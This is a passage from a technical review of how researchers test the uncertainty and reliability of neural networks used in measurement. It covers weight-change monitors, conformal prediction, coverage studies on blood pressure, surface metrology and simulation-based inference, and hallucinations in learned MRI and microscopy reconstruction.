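Esche and colleagues propose using a second network to monitor modules that continue to learn. A hash shows that a module's weights have changed but not whether the change matters, since a slight improvement and a completely different network both produce a new hash. The monitor learns to predict the module's outputs and then compares its predictions with new outputs. If the agreement drops about 3% below its initial level, the monitor issues a warning. Otherwise it learns from the new outputs too.

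The team tested this on the vehicle network:

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Several rounds of retraining with more images | No warning |
| Replacement by a larger network for the same task | No warning |
| Replacement by the network that also recognises horses and birds | Agreement fell below 40%, which triggers a warning |

The monitor can therefore detect a gross change of task without access to the weights, which is useful when a supplier keeps them secret. It cannot detect errors that the first network made from the start, because it learns to reproduce them. Esche and colleagues also acknowledge that it can miss gradual changes. If the network gets slightly worse every week and the monitor learns from the new outputs, the two can continue to match while both become less accurate.

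The monitor is also imprecise. When the first network was ResNet50, a standard model, the two networks agreed on only 77% of images after the initial training. In a window of 250 images, that agreement would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, and about one window in eight would fall at least 3 points below the average. A longer window would give fewer false alarms but slower warnings. For a measurement, a small random sample of parts with reference values is more informative than many comparisons between two networks.

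Esche and colleagues' main objection to OIML's method is the storage it needs. They report that each set of weights in the smaller network takes 92.8 MB, or about 80 bytes per weight. Stored as ordinary four-byte numbers, the weights would take 4.6 MB. An instrument that retrained every night would then produce about 1.7 GB of weights a year, which fits on a memory card. For a network of this size, storage is not a good reason to give up an exact record of the weights.

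### Which rules bind a research laboratory

Much of this guidance is voluntary, even for the organisations it addresses:

| Document | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Accredited laboratories, for the work that their accreditation covers |
| EU Measuring Instruments Directive | Makers of the kinds of instruments it regulates |
| OIML D 31 | OIML's committees must consider it; it binds manufacturers only through national law |
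| WELMEC guides | Nobody; manufacturers can comply with the directive in other ways |
| UKAS and DAkkS bulletin | Nobody, but it explains duties that accredited organisations already have |

A university group that uses a neural network to measure pores for a journal article usually does not have to follow any of these rules unless a contract or funder requires it. An accredited testing laboratory that uses the same network could be subject to ISO/IEC 17025.

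The group can still adopt the parts that take little work. It can save the hash of the weights with every result, keep the raw images, rerun a fixed set of images after each update, and write down in advance what counts as a failure. This might take a day or two to set up, and would let someone else find out later which results a faulty version affected. Obtaining hundreds or thousands of independent reference values takes far more work, and none of the documents in the table sets a minimum number, even for those who must follow them.

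## Experiments that test whether stated intervals contain the true value

Few laboratories can afford thousands of reference values of their own, but public datasets and simulations provide enough for researchers to test stated uncertainties directly. A network gives an interval for each case, and the researchers calculate the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the known value.

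### Hits, misses and averages

Suppose a network measures 1,000 parts of known length and gives a 95% interval for each. If the intervals are right, about 950 of them should contain the true length. This count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 7, so 940 would be unremarkable, but 900 would mean that the intervals are too narrow.

Intervals can contain the true value at the correct overall rate but still fail badly for one kind of part. If 900 of the parts are matt and 100 are shiny, 95% intervals might contain the true length for 99% of the matt parts and only 59% of the shiny ones. That makes 891 + 59 = 950 hits out of 1,000, exactly the intended rate, yet an inspector measuring a shiny part gets an interval that misses about two times in five. Counting hits separately for each kind of part reveals this, but each count then rests on fewer cases.

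Interval width also matters, because a network could reach 95% coverage by giving extremely wide intervals in 95% of cases and extremely narrow ones in the other 5%. Researchers therefore look for the narrowest intervals that still have the right coverage.

### Conformal prediction with nine pores

Conformal prediction uses known errors to set the width of the intervals in the first place. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, explain the method for makers and users of medical sensors. It works the same way for a network that measures pores:

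1. The laboratory takes some pores that played no part in training and measures them with a reference instrument. Suppose there are nine, and the network's errors, ignoring their signs, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 12 and 20 µm.
2. It chooses a coverage, say 80%, and multiplies it by the number of pores plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here, 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. It takes the eighth smallest error, which is 12 µm.
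4. For every new pore, it reports the network's output ± 12 µm. An output of 400 µm becomes an interval from 388 to 412 µm.

This works because, if the laboratory drew all ten pores in the same way, the new pore's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 12 µm. The argument holds whatever the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network, although a poor network produces wide intervals.

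With n calibration cases and a chosen coverage of 1 − α, the interval contains the true value with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), provided no two errors are equal. A 95% interval needs at least 19 cases. With only nine, for example, the method would require the tenth smallest error, which does not exist.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of nine pores that the laboratory might have drawn. The long-run coverage of the intervals varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around 80%. With 1,000 pores in each set, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points.

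The basic method also gives a clear pore and a blurred one the same interval, ± 12 µm. If the network outputs a standard uncertainty for each pore, the laboratory can divide each error by that uncertainty before sorting. The sorted ratios give a multiplier, such as 1.6, which the laboratory applies to every later uncertainty from the network. The interval width then varies from pore to pore, but the coverage guarantee still holds only on average over all pores.

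Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the ten pores was equally likely. Distribution shift violates it. Suppose the lamp fades and all errors double, but the program still prints ± 12 µm. The interval then contains the true diameter only if the error would have been 6 µm or less before the lamp faded, as it was for five of the nine calibration pores. Coverage therefore falls from 80% to roughly 55%.

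### Blood pressure from known and new patients

Harris and colleagues wrote their guide for QUMPHY, a European metrology project on the optical pulse signals that smartwatches record. The watch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back as the blood pulses. A network can use this signal to estimate blood pressure or detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

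The guide's findings on uncertainty come from *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight methods. Four are built into the network itself: a single network that outputs a mean and a variance, dropout, ensembles, and quantile regression, which learns the two ends of the interval directly. The other four adjust the output afterwards with separate calibration data: conformal prediction, temperature scaling (which, for intervals, multiplies every stated variance by one factor), isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function from stated to observed uncertainty), and Venn-ABERS, a relative of conformal prediction for labels.

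The blood pressure data were ten-second recordings from surgical patients, with reference values from a sensor in an artery. Bench and colleagues divided the data in two ways. In one, the same 1,293 patients appear in the training, calibration and test sets. In the other, each patient appears in only one set, and the sets contain 1,158, 45 and 144 patients respectively. The table gives coverage for systolic pressure, the higher number in a blood pressure reading, using the larger of their two networks. Bench and colleagues report coverage as a fraction of the intended level, and we have converted these fractions back to actual coverage.

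| Method | 68% intervals, known patients | 68% intervals, new patients | 95% intervals, known patients | 95% intervals, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 66% | 65% | 93% | 94% |
| Single network, conformal | 68% | 59% | 96% | 95% |
| Quantile regression | 65% | 65% | 94% | 95% |
| Quantile regression, conformal | 67% | 61% | 95% | 95% |
| Ensemble | 76% | 68% | 97% | 96% |
| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 70% | 63% | 95% | 94% |

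Conformal prediction worked as intended for known patients but made the 68% intervals worse for new patients. Bench and colleagues call this unexpected and suspect that the calibration patients differed too much from the test patients.

Chance may explain much of the shortfall. The calibration set has 16,200 recordings but only 45 people. If each person's recordings tend to err together, the set carries little more information than 45 independent recordings, and coverage would vary by about 7 percentage points from one group of 45 to another. The choice of 144 test patients adds about 4 points of variation, so a 9-point shortfall would not be very surprising. Temperature scaling on the same 45 people also lowered coverage for new patients, which is consistent with those 45 happening to be easier cases. A laboratory in this position needs more patients, since more recordings of the same patients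 would hardly help.

Bench and colleagues found no method that was best on every measure. Harris and colleagues advise choosing a method by how well it performs on small groups of cases, and generally prefer methods that include both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### When the yardstick misleads

The fibrillation test used wristband recordings from 175 people. A network that outputs probabilities has no interval to check, so Bench and colleagues measured confidence calibration. Their main measure groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For an ensemble of the larger network, isotonic regression reduced this gap from 0.074 to 0.050. But when they measured each class separately, the gap grew from 0.013 to 0.182 for recordings without fibrillation and from 0.186 to 0.264 for recordings with it. They conclude that such methods favour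 the overall average and the more common class.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because even perfect probabilities fail the test. Suppose a network gives 400 of 1,000 recordings an 80% probability of fibrillation and the other 600 a 10% probability, and both figures are exactly right. Then 320 + 60 = 380 recordings show fibrillation, the same proportion as in the real test data. The network correctly predicted fibrillation in 320 of these with 80% confidence, but predicted a normal rhythm in the other 60 with 90% confidence. The average gap between confidence and outcome is therefore (320 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.9)/380 = 0.31. For the 620 recordings without fibrillation it is 0.19. Both are close to the figures that Bench and colleagues report after isotonic regression.

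A doctor reading the result does not know the true class, so a fairer test would group recordings by something known beforehand, such as signal quality or the network's answer. Isotonic regression did, however, reduce the share of fibrillation recordings that the ensemble recognised from 61% to 46%.

Another measure in the study compares the network's error rate with the entropy of its probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly they are spread. If a network is 90% confident in one of two classes and is right 90% of the time, its error rate is 0.10 but the entropy is 0.47, so the measure shows a large calibration error where there is none. In *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, Thompson and Desai (2026) generated up to ten million perfectly calibrated predictions and found that this measure never approached zero. They propose a replacement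 that does approach zero for such predictions.

### Blood pressure in four outside datasets

The split by patient was a mild form of distribution shift, since all the patients came from the same collection of surgical records. Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) tested larger shifts in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*. They trained networks on the same surgical patients and tested them, without any adjustment, on four datasets from other sources. Two came from intensive care, one from a laboratory study of 40 mostly healthy people, and one from 218 people with cardiovascular disease, whose recordings lasted only two seconds.

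The stated uncertainties grew less than the errors did. For a single network without dropout, the mean absolute error in systolic pressure rose by about 50%, from 12.8 mmHg for the surgical patients to 19.3 mmHg for the people with cardiovascular disease. The stated standard uncertainty rose by only 15%, from 10.9 to 12.6 mmHg. Moulaeifard and colleagues do not report coverage directly, but if the errors were normally distributed, intervals of plus or minus two standard uncertainties would contain the true pressure about 83% of the time for the surgical patients and 70% for the others, instead of 95%.

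Ensembles responded better to unfamiliar data. The spread between the predictions of an ensemble's networks rose, as it should, from 4.0 to 10.7 mmHg for the people with cardiovascular disease.

Moulaeifard and colleagues compared methods using the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval, so lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval. A 95% interval from 110 to 150 mmHg scores 40 if the true pressure is 145, but 240 if it is 155. An ensemble with conformal prediction had the best average score across 68% and 95% intervals for the original kind of patient (62), the people with cardiovascular disease (89) and the larger intensive-care dataset (106).

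The shift to mostly healthy people did no harm, as the best method scored 58 on them, slightly better than any method scored on the surgical patients. Calibration on surgical patients still improved most of the scores on the other data, although it made the scores of one type of ensemble much worse on the short recordings. Because the score combines interval width and misses in one number, a rise from 62 to 106 does not show how often the intervals missed the true value.

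### A roundness interval with no width

Researchers have also tested coverage on workshop measurements. In *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology*, Kucharski, Gąska and colleagues (2025) collected results from five types of instrument. They trained networks to predict two measures of roughness, Ra (the average deviation from the mean line) and Rz (based on heights from peak to valley), and the deviation of a part from perfect roundness. The networks predicted each quantity from other recorded data, such as the material and filter settings. The researchers used quantile regression to produce 90% intervals, then corrected them with conformal prediction.

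| Quantity | Coverage before | Mean width before | Coverage after | Mean width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness Ra | 98.3% | 1.21 µm | 90.5% | 0.67 µm |
| Roughness Rz | 30.2% | 3.68 µm | 90.1% | 3.05 µm |
| Roundness | 15.1% | 0.047 µm | 89.9% | 0 µm |

The correction brought all three averages to almost exactly 90%. The intervals for Rz became narrower but contained three times as many true values, so many of the original intervals must have been in the wrong place.

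An interval with no width that is right 90% of the time should raise suspicion. In the example rows that Kucharski and colleagues print, roughness instruments have a zero in the roundness column, presumably because they do not measure roundness. When the team tested a network that identifies the instrument, only 186 of the 11,820 test rows came from machines that do measure roundness. If the roundness test had the same mix, a narrow interval around zero would be right for up to 98% of the rows without containing any real roundness measurements.

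The published scores support this reading. A root-mean-square error of 0.013 µm and an R² of 0.992 (the share of the variation that the predictions explain) imply that the roundness values had a variance of 0.022 µm². We would get the same variance if the 186 rows resembled the two printed examples and all the other rows were zero. We can therefore learn almost nothing about roundness from the average coverage. Counting coverage separately for the 186 rows would take a few minutes.

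Kucharski and colleagues also trained networks to predict the standard uncertainty that the laboratories had stated for each result. The predictions were very good for the two measures of roughness, with an R² of 0.99 or more, but poor for roundness, with an R² of 0.49. They attribute the poor result to differences between the partner laboratories' roundness testers and to uncertainty budgets that left out some components. Even a high R² shows only that a network reproduces the stated uncertainties, including any errors caused by missing components.

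### Inferring parameters from simulated data

In many sciences the theory takes the form of a simulator. For example, clumps of dark matter disturb the long streams of stars around our galaxy, and a program can simulate a stream for any assumed mass of the dark-matter particle. Inferring the mass from an observed stream is much harder, because the simulation contains too many random steps for anyone to calculate the probability of a given stream directly.

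Simulation-based inference trains a network to infer a simulation's inputs from its output. The scientist draws a mass from a prior distribution, simulates a stream, stores the pair, and repeats this many thousands of times. From these pairs, the network learns to turn a stream into a posterior distribution for the mass. ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, has adopted a version of the method.

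One common variant trains only a classifier. Half of its training examples are genuine pairs of mass and stream, and in the other half the masses are shuffled. If the trained classifier gives a pair an 80% probability of being genuine, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the posterior density at that mass is four times the prior density.

Coverage is easy to test here because the true mass is known for every simulated stream. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) used months of computing to test the main algorithms of the time on seven problems, ranging from a toy example to star streams and gravitational waves. Every algorithm could produce regions that were too small and so contained the true parameters less often than stated. The same was true of an older method without neural networks, which keeps the simulated parameters whose data look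 most like the observation.

The field's usual measures of quality were not designed to detect posteriors that are too narrow. They measure how far an approximate posterior is from the exact one. In an illustration by Hermans and colleagues, a posterior that was too narrow received the same score as one that was too wide. Hermans and colleagues argue that science should prefer the wide one, because wrongly excluding the true value can misdirect research, whereas a wide region only delays progress. This argument is persuasive for a search that rules values out, but a region that is too wide can also hide a real conflict between theory and data.

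The study's main remedy was to average the posteriors of several networks, which raised coverage on average. It also pointed to local tests, which estimate coverage near a particular observation. The results are five years old and do not describe today's networks. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) revisits the study and notes that newer generative methods, such as score-based models, have appeared since. The aim is still to avoid overconfidence, which is more realistic than seeking a perfect approximation, since none will be perfect.

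Conformal prediction suits this setting unusually well because simulated calibration cases are exchangeable by construction and need only computer time to produce. But the guarantee then covers only simulated data, as with the synthetic microscope images, and Hermans and colleagues state that they assume an accurate simulator.

### The HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge

A competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 tested what happens when the simulator is wrong in known ways. Its organisers had run a contest on finding Higgs bosons ten years earlier, which attracted 1,785 teams according to *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (2024). The new competition also asked for intervals that contain the true value as often as claimed. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and the results.

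Each entrant received simulated collisions and had to estimate the signal strength, which is the number of Higgs bosons decaying to two tau particles divided by the number that standard theory predicts. The main background, Z bosons that decay in the same way, is about a thousand times more common. The test data differed from the training data in up to six ways, by amounts unknown to the entrants. Three of the six possible differences distorted the measured particle energies, and the other three changed the amounts of background.

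For each set of test data, the entry had to give a 68% interval. The final round used 1,000 trials with 100 simulated experiments each, and the true signal strength varied from trial to trial between 0.1 and 3. The score was

score = −ln(w × f(c))

where w is the average width of the intervals, c is their coverage, and f is a penalty that equals 1 when the coverage is close to 68.27% and grows when it is too low or too high. The penalty has to tolerate small deviations, because the coverage in 100 experiments varies by almost 5 percentage points by chance. Halving the width of the intervals adds 0.69 to the score, provided the coverage holds.

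Two entries tied for first place, one from a team at the Institute of High Energy Physics in Vienna and one from Ibrahim Elsharkawy at the University of Illinois. *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025) lists their final figures next to those of another method, which had a slightly different test:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
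| Top entry with the narrower intervals | 66.8% | 0.46 |
| Other top entry | 67.0% | 0.50 |
| Later method | 67.0% | 0.63 |

All three fall a little short of 68.3%. If the errors are normally distributed, widening the narrowest intervals by about 3% would close the gap. This is a very good result for data with six distortions of unknown size.

Knowing what kinds of shift to expect helped the entrants. The organisers gave them a program that applies the six distortions, so they could train on distorted data and let the intervals widen accordingly. Nobody could give Moulaeifard and colleagues an equivalent program to convert data from surgical patients into data from people with cardiovascular disease. The competition shows that networks can give reliable intervals under a shift that someone has modelled, but a real detector may also distort data in ways that nobody anticipated.

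### What counting cannot reveal

Intervals can have perfect coverage and still be useless. Hermans and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a network ignores the data and always returns the prior. Over many simulations, its 95% regions contain the true value 95% of the time.

The blood-pressure networks come close to this for new patients. The best ensemble in the table above had a mean error of 12.3 mmHg, compared with 14.9 mmHg for always guessing the median pressure of the training patients. Its 95% intervals had almost exactly the right coverage, but with errors that large they must extend about 30 mmHg on either side of the estimate. For an estimate of 130 mmHg, the interval would run from about 100 to 160 mmHg, which spans normal pressure to clear hypertension.

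A count also provides little information about a single result, although a patient or an inspector usually has only one. Harris and colleagues consider the reliability of the individual uncertainty the most relevant kind, and acknowledge that good numerical measures of it do not yet exist. The count is only as accurate as the reference values, so it would not reveal any error the network has learned from them, such as the error from the stylus that measured every groove as too wide.

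Correct coverage for single readings does not guarantee correct coverage for their mean if the readings share a model error. In the earlier example with 100 readings, intervals of ± 2.2 for single readings have the right coverage of 95%. An analyst who treats the readings as independent would report their mean with an interval of ± 0.22, which would contain the true value only about a third of the time. A test can detect this only if it measures coverage for the means themselves, using many sets of readings taken under different conditions.

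## Experiments on learned image reconstruction and denoising

Researchers measure pores, count cells or read off brightness from the images that networks output. Errors in an image carry over into these measurements, and the image rarely comes with an uncertainty interval. To find such errors, researchers run networks on data from objects whose true image they know, or nearly know, and compare the output with that image.

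### Two pixels and one reading

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the instrument measures only their sum, which is 10. The image could be (5, 5), (8, 2) or (2, 8), since each fits the reading exactly. Recovering an image from indirect measurements is an inverse problem, and this one has no unique solution. Adding an amount to one pixel and subtracting the same amount from the other doesn't change the reading. The set of all changes that leave the reading the same is the instrument's null space.

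We can split any image into a measured part and a null-space part. For example, (8, 2) is (5, 5) plus (3, −3). The reading determines the (5, 5) but not the (3, −3). A network trained on images in which the left pixel was usually four times as bright as the right will fill in (3, −3) and return (8, 2). It will be right about most images of that kind, but if the true image is (2, 8), both pixels will be wrong by 6.

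Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has the same problem on a larger scale. The scanner records spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, one line at a time. Skipping three lines out of four makes the scan four times as fast, but any pattern made up only of skipped frequencies is in the null space. Leaving out projections in X-ray tomography has a similar effect.

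Noise can make a network return the wrong image. Suppose a second reading gives one hundredth of the difference between the two pixels, which is 0.06 for (8, 2) and −0.06 for (2, 8). Without noise, a network could tell the two images apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the reading has the wrong sign 27% of the time, and a network that relies on the sign then returns the mirror image. A network that always returned (5, 5) would avoid such large errors but would never return the correct image.

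*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. If a method correctly recovers two images whose difference lies close to the null space, tiny changes in the data must cause large changes in its output. In the example, a change of 0.12 in the reading changes each pixel by 6, which is 50 times as much. The proof does not depend on the network's architecture.

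### Playing-card symbols and false blood vessels

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) ran three tests on six networks for MRI and X-ray tomography. In the first, a program searched for small changes to an image that would cause large errors in the network's reconstruction. For four of the networks, it found changes that were barely visible in the original image but caused severe errors, some of which looked like plausible anatomy.

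The second test added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images. A network trained only on pictures of ellipses reproduced none of them. Another network, Deep MRI, reproduced them clearly from a quarter of the full data, although its training images contained no letters. The third test gave the networks more data than they were trained for, which should help. Deep MRI improved, one network stayed the same, three got worse, and the sixth could not accept extra data. Deep MRI did best in the second and third tests but was one of the four networks that failed the first.

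A classical method withstood the small changes that disrupted the networks. This comparison favours the classical method, however, because the program searched for changes that would harm the network. Antun and colleagues also accept that such changes might be rare in practice. Gottschling and colleagues therefore tested Deep MRI with ordinary random noise. They used the most harmful of 100 random patterns, then the most harmful of 20, and finally a single unselected pattern. The network added a false dark area to the image.

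*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that tested networks on ordinary brain scans. The organisers took complete scans and removed three quarters or seven eighths of the lines of raw data. Eight groups reconstructed the images, and the organisers compared the results with 894 complete scans. They ranked the 19 entries by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Six radiologists then judged the three best entries in each part of the competition.

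SSIM scores agreed well with the radiologists' overall judgement. In 16 of 18 cases, the entry with the highest SSIM also got their best rating. But the radiologists noticed false blood vessels and a false sulcus, which is a groove in the surface of the brain. In some images, a network had turned an abnormality into normal-looking anatomy. The images with these invented features, which researchers call hallucinations, had high SSIM scores.

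A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A false vessel 3 pixels wide and 40 pixels long affects about 400 of the small windows in an image of 320 by 320 pixels. Even if the score fell to zero in all of them, the average would drop by only about 0.004, the same as the gap between first place (0.964) and second place (0.960) at fourfold acceleration.

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, mapped where such features occur. They split each reconstructed image into its measured part and its null-space part, as we did with the two pixels, and subtracted the true image's null-space part from the reconstruction's. The map shows errors that come from the method's assumptions and not from noise or a faulty scanner.

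They trained a U-Net, a common convolutional network for images, on 2,500 adult brain scans that used a third of the usual data. They compared it with two methods that use no training images, total variation and deep image prior. Total variation looks for an image with few changes in brightness, while deep image prior fits an untrained network to each scan separately. The table gives the median SSIM inside the regions that the maps flagged for each method.

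| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 adult scans, similar to the training data | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 69 scans of children from other scanners | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The network was clearly better on images similar to its training data, but lost nearly all of its advantage on images that were not. In one child's scan, it added distinct structures that neither of the other methods produced. The maps are a research tool, because drawing one requires the true image, which a hospital doesn't have.

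### What a data-consistency step can correct

Defenders of learned reconstruction point out that every method has to put something in the null space. According to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), classical methods often look for an image with little total variation, or one that a few simple wave-like components can describe. For the two pixels, the image with the least total variation is (5, 5), so the method would erase any real difference between them. Bhadra and colleagues found the same kind of error in the adult scans, where total-variation reconstruction smoothed away fine structures that the U-Net recovered.

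This is a good argument against treating classical images as neutral. But the assumptions behind a classical method are written down, so an analyst can work out beforehand that it will blur a fine texture. The analyst cannot tell from a U-Net's weights which structures it will add to an image of a child's brain.

Defenders also argue that developers can force the image to agree with the data. Suppose the reading, which is the sum of two pixels, was 10, but the network returns (9, 3), which sums to 12. A data-consistency step subtracts 1 from each pixel to give (8, 2). In MRI, the program converts the network's image into frequencies, restores the measured values at the frequencies the scanner measured, and converts the result back into an image. Many networks alternate several times between a data-consistency step and a learned one.

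The step guarantees that the image reproduces the measured data, and it requires no knowledge of the true image. But it does not change the image's null-space component. If the true image is (2, 8), correcting (9, 3) to (8, 2) reduces the root-mean-square error only from 6.1 to 6.0. The leading entries in the fastMRI challenge used networks with this kind of step, and some still produced false vessels.

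The guarantee also depends on an accurate description of the scanner. Bhadra and colleagues added an error to their simulated data that none of the three methods accounted for, and the same false structure appeared in all three images. Similarly, if a patient moves during a scan, a strict consistency step forces the image to fit data that no motionless patient could have produced. With noisy data, the developer has to allow some disagreement between the image and the data, or the step copies the noise into the image. A feature can then go undetected if its effect on the data is within the permitted disagreement, as well as if it lies in the null space.

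### A missing cyst and eleven satellite images

These networks date from 2020 or earlier, and later ones give better images. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, 2026) therefore ask what any network could achieve with the same data. If two realistic images fit the data equally well, any single reconstruction must differ from at least one of them by at least half the difference between the two. For the two-pixel images (8, 2) and (2, 8), the reconstruction with the smallest worst-case error is (5, 5), which is wrong by 3 in each pixel whichever image is correct.

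They demonstrated the problem using a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain. They cut the cyst out of one scan, kept only the part that an eightfold-accelerated scan cannot detect (the part in its null space), and blended it into another scan. The result still looked like a brain with a cyst, but its data were almost identical to those of the brain without one. A U-Net from the fastMRI project returned nearly the same image for both, with no cyst. A newer network might show the cyst, but it would then show it in the healthy brain too.

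When they tried this with a larger mass, much of the mass showed up in the measured data. A network whose images are consistent with the data could not produce that mass from a scan without it. A radiologist can therefore use the procedure to check one suspicious feature without knowing the true image. The procedure needs a precise, linear description of the scanner, and someone has to judge whether the altered image looks realistic.

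Iagaru and colleagues also tested a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Each run starts from different noise, so the outputs can differ. The model sharpened satellite images from 10 m to 2.5 m per pixel. The team changed a detail in the null space of a sharp image, meaning one that blurring removes, and ran the model 11 times on the blurred version. The outputs resembled those for the unchanged image. In a separate test on more than 160,000 small patches, the model's errors were often close to the theoretical minimum, apparently because it returned slightly blurred compromises between possible images.

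Running a diffusion model several times can reveal an ambiguity that a single image does not show. If the left pixel was brighter in 90% of the training images, an ideal model returns (2, 8) in one run out of ten, and 11 runs have a 69% chance of including it at least once. But if the left pixel is brighter in only half of this hospital's patients, the model will still make it brighter in nine runs out of ten, as in the training images, and the spread between runs will understate the uncertainty.

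*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes errors that a viewer can spot in the image alone from plausible but false details that can only be detected by comparing the image with the ground truth. Neither the usual quality scores nor agreement with the data directly tests for these plausible errors.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study by Hakim and colleagues of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial learned method for faster MRI. Of the accelerated sequences, 95.7% matched or exceeded the image quality of the standard scans, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. In two patients, the artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, and other scans confirmed that there were no lesions. "Artefact" covers any visible flaw, and the faster scan itself can cause some of them, so the 84.8% is not a rate of invented anatomy.

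Hospitals still have good reasons to use these products. In *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, Haller et al. (2025) cite shorter waiting lists, more comfortable patients and less blur from movement. They also warn that very high acceleration can make lesions disappear or create false ones. That fits the fastMRI results, in which the radiologists were much happier with images at fourfold acceleration than at eightfold.

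### Restored cells and their brighter references

Fluorescence microscopes record light from glowing dyes or proteins in a sample. The light that makes them glow also damages living cells and bleaches the dyes, so biologists want short, weak exposures, which produce noisy images. A neural network can denoise these images. Microscopy has an advantage over MRI here, because a researcher can often photograph the same sample again with more light and use that image as a reference.

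The data for *DeBCR*, a recent denoising network, have the usual paired design. Researchers imaged flatworms and beetle embryos at three low laser powers, then again with more power and a longer exposure. *Comparison of deep learning approaches for extreme low-SNR image restoration* provides 17,568 paired images of this kind, in 15 sets that differ in specimen, dye and exposure, and compares five denoising networks on them. The brighter images also contain some noise. For *Multi-Marker Similarity enables reduced-reference and interpretable image quality assessment in optical microscopy* (2025), researchers made each reference by averaging 50 noisy images, which reduces independent noise by a factor of about seven.

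The best of these studies go beyond comparing pixels and repeat the measurement a biologist would make. *Cellpose3*, which presents a program that cleans up images and outlines the cells in them, counted cells that appeared in the restored images but not in the reference. The rate of these false cells was about the same as in the noisy originals, so the study found no quantitative evidence of hallucination. This is good evidence for anyone who wants to count cells, but weaker evidence about finer structures inside a cell, which the count ignores.

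Comparing a network's output with measurements from a different instrument is an even stronger check, because that instrument is unlikely to share the network's errors. *Physics-embedded neural computational electron microscopy for quantitative 4D nanometrology* (2026) describes a network that computes the height of a surface from electron microscope images. The network's heights across the steps on a graphene-coated copper foil agreed with those from an atomic force microscope, which scans the surface with a fine tip. Such a comparison could also support traceability if the second instrument is calibrated.

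The same researchers also ran a cycle test. They fed the computed surface into a simulator to produce artificial electron images, then ran the network on those images to see whether it returned the same surface. This check is weaker because a wrong surface can pass it. In the two-pixel example, the network turns a sum of 10 into (8, 2), the simulator turns (8, 2) back into 10, and the network returns (8, 2) again, even if the true image is (2, 8).

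Researchers also have to be clear about which quantity they are testing against the reference. *Blind spatially varying PSF estimation for fluorescence microscopy* (2026) presents a network that estimates a microscope's blur so that another network can remove it. When the restored images were compared with sharper images of the same samples, median scores improved in every group. As the paper points out, this comparison tests the restored image and not the estimated blur, so reporting the microscope's resolution requires another experiment.

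### How a better score can hide a worse measurement

Besides SSIM, the most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(range² / mean squared error)

It is expressed in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Take an image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 100 and random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A network reduces the noise to 2 but may also make one other mistake:

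| Image | Effect on the measurement | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | None on average | 20.0 dB |
| Denoised, no other change | None | 34.0 dB |
| Denoised, but a faint spot of 5 by 5 pixels, 10 units bright, is missing | Count is one too low | 33.7 dB |
| Denoised, but a cell of 1,000 pixels has dimmed from 40 to 38 units | Brightness is 5% too low | 33.6 dB |
| Denoised, but a bar 20 pixels wide, 50 long and 40 units bright is one pixel too wide | Width is 5% too large | 29.2 dB |

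All four denoised images score far better than the original because the score averages over 10,000 pixels, nearly all of which improved. Yet the original is better for some measurements. Averaging the spot's 25 noisy pixels gives 10 ± 2 units, so an analyst could detect the spot. Averaging the cell's 1,000 noisy pixels gives its brightness to within about 0.3 units, whereas the denoised value is wrong by 2 units.

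*Filling of incomplete sinograms from sparse PET detector configurations* applies a U-Net to positron emission tomography (PET), which maps a radioactive tracer in the body. The network filled in the data that a scanner with fewer detectors would miss. Contrast recovery averaged 100% across scans, with a standard deviation of 2%. However, some low-contrast regions were missing from the images, which matters more than the average when a doctor is looking for a faint tumour.

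Poor images can get the highest scores on some metrics. For *LensPlus* (2025), a network that sharpens microscope images, PSNR and a version of SSIM were highest for almost blank images. In the study with 50-image references, choosing the denoised image with the highest correlation led to too much smoothing, and choosing by SSIM tended to do the same in two of the three colour channels.

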